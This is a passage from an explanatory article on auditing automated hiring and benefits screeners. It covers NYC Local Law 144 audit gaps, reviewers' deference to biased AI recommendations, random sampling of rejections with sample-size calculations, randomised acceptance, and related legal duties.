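The audits can also miss the gaps between groups they are meant to find. For tools that produce scores, the law requires a comparison of the share of each group that scored above the median, whatever threshold the employer uses. If 52 of 100 men and 48 of 100 women score above the median, the women's rate divided by the men's is 0.92. But an employer that interviews only the top 20 scorers might interview 14 men and 6 women, a ratio of 0.43.

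Gerchick and colleagues found that 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. If everyone with missing data belonged to a single group, the true values of 70% of the published impact ratios could be below 0.8. Under a milder assumption, 28% could be. The law also lets employers pool their data, so an employer can publish an audit that covers few or none of its own applicants. About 16% of the audit reports used test data instead of real applicants, and in at least one case the auditor produced the scores with a random number generator.

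For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023, spending up to half an hour on each, and found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law, because it covers only tools that replace or substantially assist human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The paper calls this "null compliance" because an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer is breaking the law.

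Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in those reports were below 0.8. But auditors in a companion study said that many, perhaps most, tools on the market fall below 0.8, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then not published it. Published audits may therefore be unrepresentative in much the same way as the records of accepted applicants.

The state comptroller examined how the city enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025 and called the system ineffective. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department responsible. That department had reviewed 32 companies' audits and found one problem, but the comptroller found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*,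 by Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells these audits, reports that the department agreed to adopt ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. The department declined to investigate why so few people complain, or to set up ways of finding violations without a complaint.

Better enforcement would produce more audits, but they would still measure selection rates. Those rates are useful for deciding where to look more closely, especially when the auditor calculates them for each position, because the pymetrics gaps mostly disappeared in pooled data. Sarah Bana, a co-author of the pymetrics study, advises employers to require position-level reporting in their vendor contracts, according to HCAMag's *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*.

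### Human review and deference to the score

Many employers rely on a person to catch the software's mistakes. In one survey, 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said they did not reject anyone without human review, according to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems’ hiring biases, study finds* (2025). How much this helps depends on which applications the person reads and what they know about the software's recommendations.

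Reviewers who see only the people the software passed can reject more of them but cannot reinstate anyone it rejected. Their work can also make the software look better than it is. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) describes research in which a language model marked job advertisements that allowed remote work. About 95% of the advertisements it marked were for remote jobs. Checking only those advertisements could not show how many remote jobs the model had missed, and it was the misses that distorted the research results.

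Reviewers who see every applicant may still follow the software. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people in the United States chose candidates for 16 occupations. In each round, participants had four minutes to read five CVs and pick three people to interview. Two candidates were White men and two were men from one other racial group, all equally well qualified. The fifth was unqualified and was included to check that participants were paying attention. Participants did one round without AI and three with simulated AI recommendations that were balanced, moderately biased or severely biased. The moderate bias either matched what the researchers had measured in real language models or was the same size in the opposite direction.

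The table shows the estimated chance that a participant picked more White than non-White candidates, based on 1,526 rounds.

| AI recommendations | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Balanced | 49% | 54% |
| Moderately favoured White candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Only White candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Moderately favoured non-White candidates | 25% | 23% |
| Only non-White candidates | 9% | 14% |

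With moderate bias, participants favoured each group about as often as the AI did. They resisted slightly when the bias was severe. Even participants who rated the recommendations as poor were swayed by them in some conditions. When the AI recommended only non-White candidates for high-status jobs, these participants were about 45 percentage points less likely to favour White candidates.

The participants were not professional recruiters, and no real jobs were at stake. Because the four main candidates were equally qualified, following the AI did not mean choosing someone worse, so recruiters might resist more when software rejects a clearly stronger applicant. But participants picked the unqualified candidate in 15% of the original rounds, although the AI never recommended him. Those rounds, which the researchers excluded, suggest that four minutes was too little for many people to read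 five CVs carefully. The participants also had every CV in front of them, whereas a busy recruiter may never open the low-ranked ones.

Wilson and colleagues also had some participants take an unconscious bias test first. This shifted choices by about 13% in some comparisons, but none of those differences was statistically significant by itself. A simpler safeguard is for reviewers to record their own decision before seeing the score. Without AI recommendations, participants showed no significant preference for either group.

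### Test files with known answers

A test file is an application for which the tester already knows the correct result. A benefits agency can invent a mother with two children and wages just below the limit for a family of three, and see whether the software approves her. Tennessee could have discovered its household errors this way if its tests had included such a family. An employer can do the same with CVs written for its own job advertisements, using Castleman and colleagues' method. Testers can also change one irrelevant detail of a real file and run it again, as Collier did at St George's.

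These tests are cheap, put no applicant at risk and can be repeated whenever the software changes. But they cover only the cases the tester thought of, and the share of test files the software wrongly rejects can differ from its miss rate among real applicants. Suppose an agency tests 200 eligible claimants, 150 with a regular salary and 50 with irregular hours. The software approves every salaried claimant and 40 of the others, so it wrongly rejects 5% of the test claimants. If half of the real eligible claimants work irregular hours, its miss rate would be 10%.

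Results for one job may not hold for another. Castleman and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, chose the better of two software engineers 94% of the time but the better of two nurse practitioners 86% of the time. For Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model, the figures were 72% and 59%. On average, models were slightly better at recognising differences in educational credentials (85%) than in soft skills (81%). Castleman and colleagues say that a valid screener must pass their test, but that passing is not enough to show a screener is valid.

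A failed test reveals a fault but doesn't identify the people the fault has affected. If software wrongly rejects a test case for a made-up mother of two, the agency still has to search its real refusals for families like hers.

### Random review of rejections

Suppose the 1,000 applicants in the earlier example are applying for a benefit, and reviewers can check who is eligible. The agency approves 200 applicants, of whom 140 qualify, and refuses 800. Reviewers pick 100 of the refusals at random, establish the facts of each case and find that 12 of those people were eligible.

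If 12% of all refusals are wrong, the screener wrongly refused 96 people. The 95% confidence interval for the error rate runs from about 7% to 20%, or 56 to 158 people. Sensitivity is then 140/(140 + 96), or 59%, with an interval from 47% to 71%. Before the review, the agency knew only that the screener's sensitivity was between 15% and 100%. Even at 71%, the screener would miss more than a quarter of eligible people.

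The reviewers need to do more than reread the file. If someone works 100 hours a month but never managed to prove it, the file will support the refusal. The investigators who check refused unemployment claims every week therefore also question claimants and employers.

#### How many cases to review

To estimate an error rate p to within a margin d, with 95% confidence, the agency needs about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

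reviews. For an error rate of 5% and a margin of two percentage points, n is 456. This number is almost the same for 8,000 refusals as for 8 million. With only 800 refusals, about 290 reviews would do, because the sample would cover a large part of the total.

Reviewers can find no errors in a sample even when some refusals were wrong. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) gives the exact upper limit on the error rate when n reviewed refusals contain no errors, which at 95% confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). With 300 reviewed, the error rate could still be about 1%. One per cent of 8,000 refusals is 80 people, so if the agency had correctly approved only 140, its sensitivity could be as low as 64%.

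Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari also prove that no audit can do much better. Auditors can't put an upper limit on misses by checking accepted cases, however many they check. To rule out m or more misses among N rejections, the number of reviews must grow in proportion to N/m, even if the auditor chooses each case based on earlier results. At 95% confidence, ruling out 80 or more misses among 8,000 rejections takes about 300 reviews that find no misses, and ruling out 8 or more takes well over 2,000.

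Their guarantees hold only if the organisation settles on the screener and the audit rules before anyone looks at the results. If the agency adjusts its software to fix the 12 errors, it has to draw a new sample, rather than reuse the same 100 cases, to show that the new version works.

#### Sampling near the threshold

Errors are often most common just below the threshold, so it makes sense to review a larger share of cases there. Suppose 200 of the 800 refused people scored just below it. Reviewers take 50 of them and 50 of the other 600, and find 15 errors in the first batch (30%) and 3 in the second (6%). That implies 60 wrongful refusals near the threshold and 36 further down, or 96 in all. The agency has to scale up each batch separately, because applying the combined error rate of 18 in 100 to all 800 refusals would give an overestimate of 144.

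This design's margin of error is only about 8% smaller than that of a simple random sample of 100. Its main advantage is that reviewers find 18 wrongly refused people, whom the agency can then pay, instead of about 12.

If reviewers took all 100 cases from just below the threshold, they would learn nothing about the other 600. Some serious errors occur far from the threshold. At the University of Texas, for example, GRADE disagreed most with human reviewers about applicants well below its cut-off. A file the software could not read properly may also end up near the bottom.

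#### Reviewers who don't know the score

Reviewers should not see the software's score or reasons, because people readily follow recommendations. In *Governance by Evidence* (2025), a study of the data used in published prediction models, a human reviewer checked an automated pipeline by examining a sample of 1,000 from about 19,400 publications without seeing the AI's labels or explanations. When reviewing refusals, the agency should also mix in some approved cases. Otherwise reviewers know that the software rejected every file they open.

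Reviewers sometimes mark correct refusals as wrong, which distorts the measured error rate most when real errors are rare. If 5% of refusals are wrong and reviewers also mark 5% of the correct ones as wrong, the apparent error rate nearly doubles to about 10%. A second reviewer should therefore check every apparent error. Reviewers can also miss errors. If they recognise only 80% of wrongful refusals and flag no correct ones, an observed rate of 12% means a true rate of 15%, or 120 people in 800 instead of 96.

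### Why future success needs randomised acceptance

A reviewer who rereads a rejected job application can check whether the applicant had the required licence, but not whether they would have been good at the job. If the reviewer and the software disagree about that, either could be right. Such a review, like the 1979 test at St George's, measures only the software's agreement with human judgement.

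To find out whether rejected people would have succeeded, the organisation has to accept a few of them at random. Bana recommends that employers do this periodically and track how those people perform. If they do about as well as everyone else, the tool is, in Bana's words, "generating artificial scarcity". Many companies keep screening results and performance records in separate systems, so somebody has to link them first. The results may take a year or more to arrive, and the vendor may have changed the model by then, so the employer should record which version rejected each person.

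Screening for many jobs requires both methods. A hospital hiring nurses could use random review to find out how often its software misreads a licence, and randomised acceptance to find out how well the software predicts performance.

### Objections to looking for wrongful rejections

The most obvious objection to manual review is the time it takes. At 20 minutes per case, as in the study coordinator's chart reviews in San Antonio, 100 reviews take about 33 hours and 456 take 152 hours. That is a lot for a small clinic but very little for a vendor that scores millions of applications, because the required sample barely grows with the number of rejections. A small organisation can start with fewer cases. If the first 59 contain no errors, the error rate is probably below 5%. If they contain several, the organisation already knows it has a problem.

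Privacy is a more serious concern for medical and financial records. Rejected people may not expect another staff member to read their file, and checking their eligibility may mean contacting an employer or a doctor. Reviewers can often work without names, and the review affects only a small share of people. Organisations also delete rejected applications to protect privacy, which makes a later review impossible. They can avoid this conflict by drawing the sample soon after the decisions and deleting the rest on schedule.

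Randomised acceptance can be unfair to the people it displaces. Suppose an organisation with 200 places gives 40 of them to people it would have rejected, of whom 15% succeed. If half of the 40 people they replace would have succeeded, the organisation loses 14 successes, and 20 suitable people lose a place so that it can test its screening. A faulty screener also denies places to suitable people, and will keep doing so until somebody measures its errors. That justifies a small trial, but not placing the whole burden on the people displaced. Adding places for the trial is fairer. An employer could hold 40 extra interviews for £8,000, at £200 each, without displacing anyone from the interview list, and randomly reviewing rejected claims for an entitlement displaces nobody either.

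Organisations may also fear that evidence of their errors will be used against them. Under Local Law 144, an employer that publishes nothing risks fines of at most $547,500 a year, according to *Null Compliance*, whereas a discrimination case based on a published audit could cost far more. No federal rule protects employers that publish such audits. DLA Piper suggests having outside counsel review existing audits under legal privilege, so that employers can fix problems before they become liabilities. Privilege may encourage employers to look for errors, but it also makes it easier to withhold the results from the people affected, as Workday has been able to do with its bias tests.

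This fear is more justified for comparisons between groups than for an overall miss rate. An American employer that finds it has missed 100 good engineers, with no sign of discrimination, has mainly learned that it is hiring badly. The risk arises when it breaks the result down by race, sex or age, which it should also do. Lawmakers could reduce that risk by protecting employers that review a random sample, report the result and promptly correct the errors, while leaving applicants free to sue on other evidence. A public agency has a weaker case for not checking, because it owes the benefit to everyone it has wrongly refused.

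### What the law requires on rejected cases

The clearest legal duties to re-examine rejections are in American public benefits, where federal rules make states review samples of refused unemployment and food assistance cases. Hiring has no equivalent duty. Under the EEOC's guidelines on employee selection, employers should show that a test is valid if it has an adverse impact on some group. That doesn't apply to a tool that rejects suitable people from every group at the same rate. New York City's Local Law 144 requires only that audits calculate selection or scoring rates and impact ratios. As *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out, its rules leave open how auditors get access to a tool, what evidence they collect and how they interpret it. An auditor could examine rejected applications, but the law doesn't require it.

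The EU AI Act's postponed duties for high-risk systems go further. From December 2, 2027, developers of high-risk screening tools will have to test them, state how accurate they are and monitor them after sale. Organisations that use the tools will have to assign trained people to oversee them and generally keep the tools' logs for at least six months. Developers will also have to design the tools so that these overseers can stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on the output.

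None of this requires anyone to review rejections. The Act does not require developers to include the miss rate when they report accuracy, so a developer could report only the share of all decisions that were correct. For hiring, education and benefits, developers generally assess their own compliance. But the logs will make it easier for an organisation or regulator to draw a random sample of rejections, if it chooses to.

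Independent researchers have no general right to these records in either place. The EU's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers access to some data from very large online platforms, but it does not cover ordinary employers or most companies that sell screening software. "There's just not really any way to get data," Rishi Bommasani says in Stanford's *AI hiring tools show racial bias*. Aylin Caliskan, senior author on the Washington experiment, says privacy concerns make real hiring data almost impossible to get, which is partly why the experiment used invented candidates.

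Bommasani and colleagues could study pymetrics only because the company agreed to share its data. Companies are more likely to agree when they expect good results, so studies that rely on voluntary access will tend to make screening look better than it is. To reveal wrongful rejections, a right of access would have to cover the rejected cases, their scores and enough information to check eligibility or follow later outcomes. Researchers would also have to draw the sample themselves, because a company that selects the files can leave out its worst mistakes.
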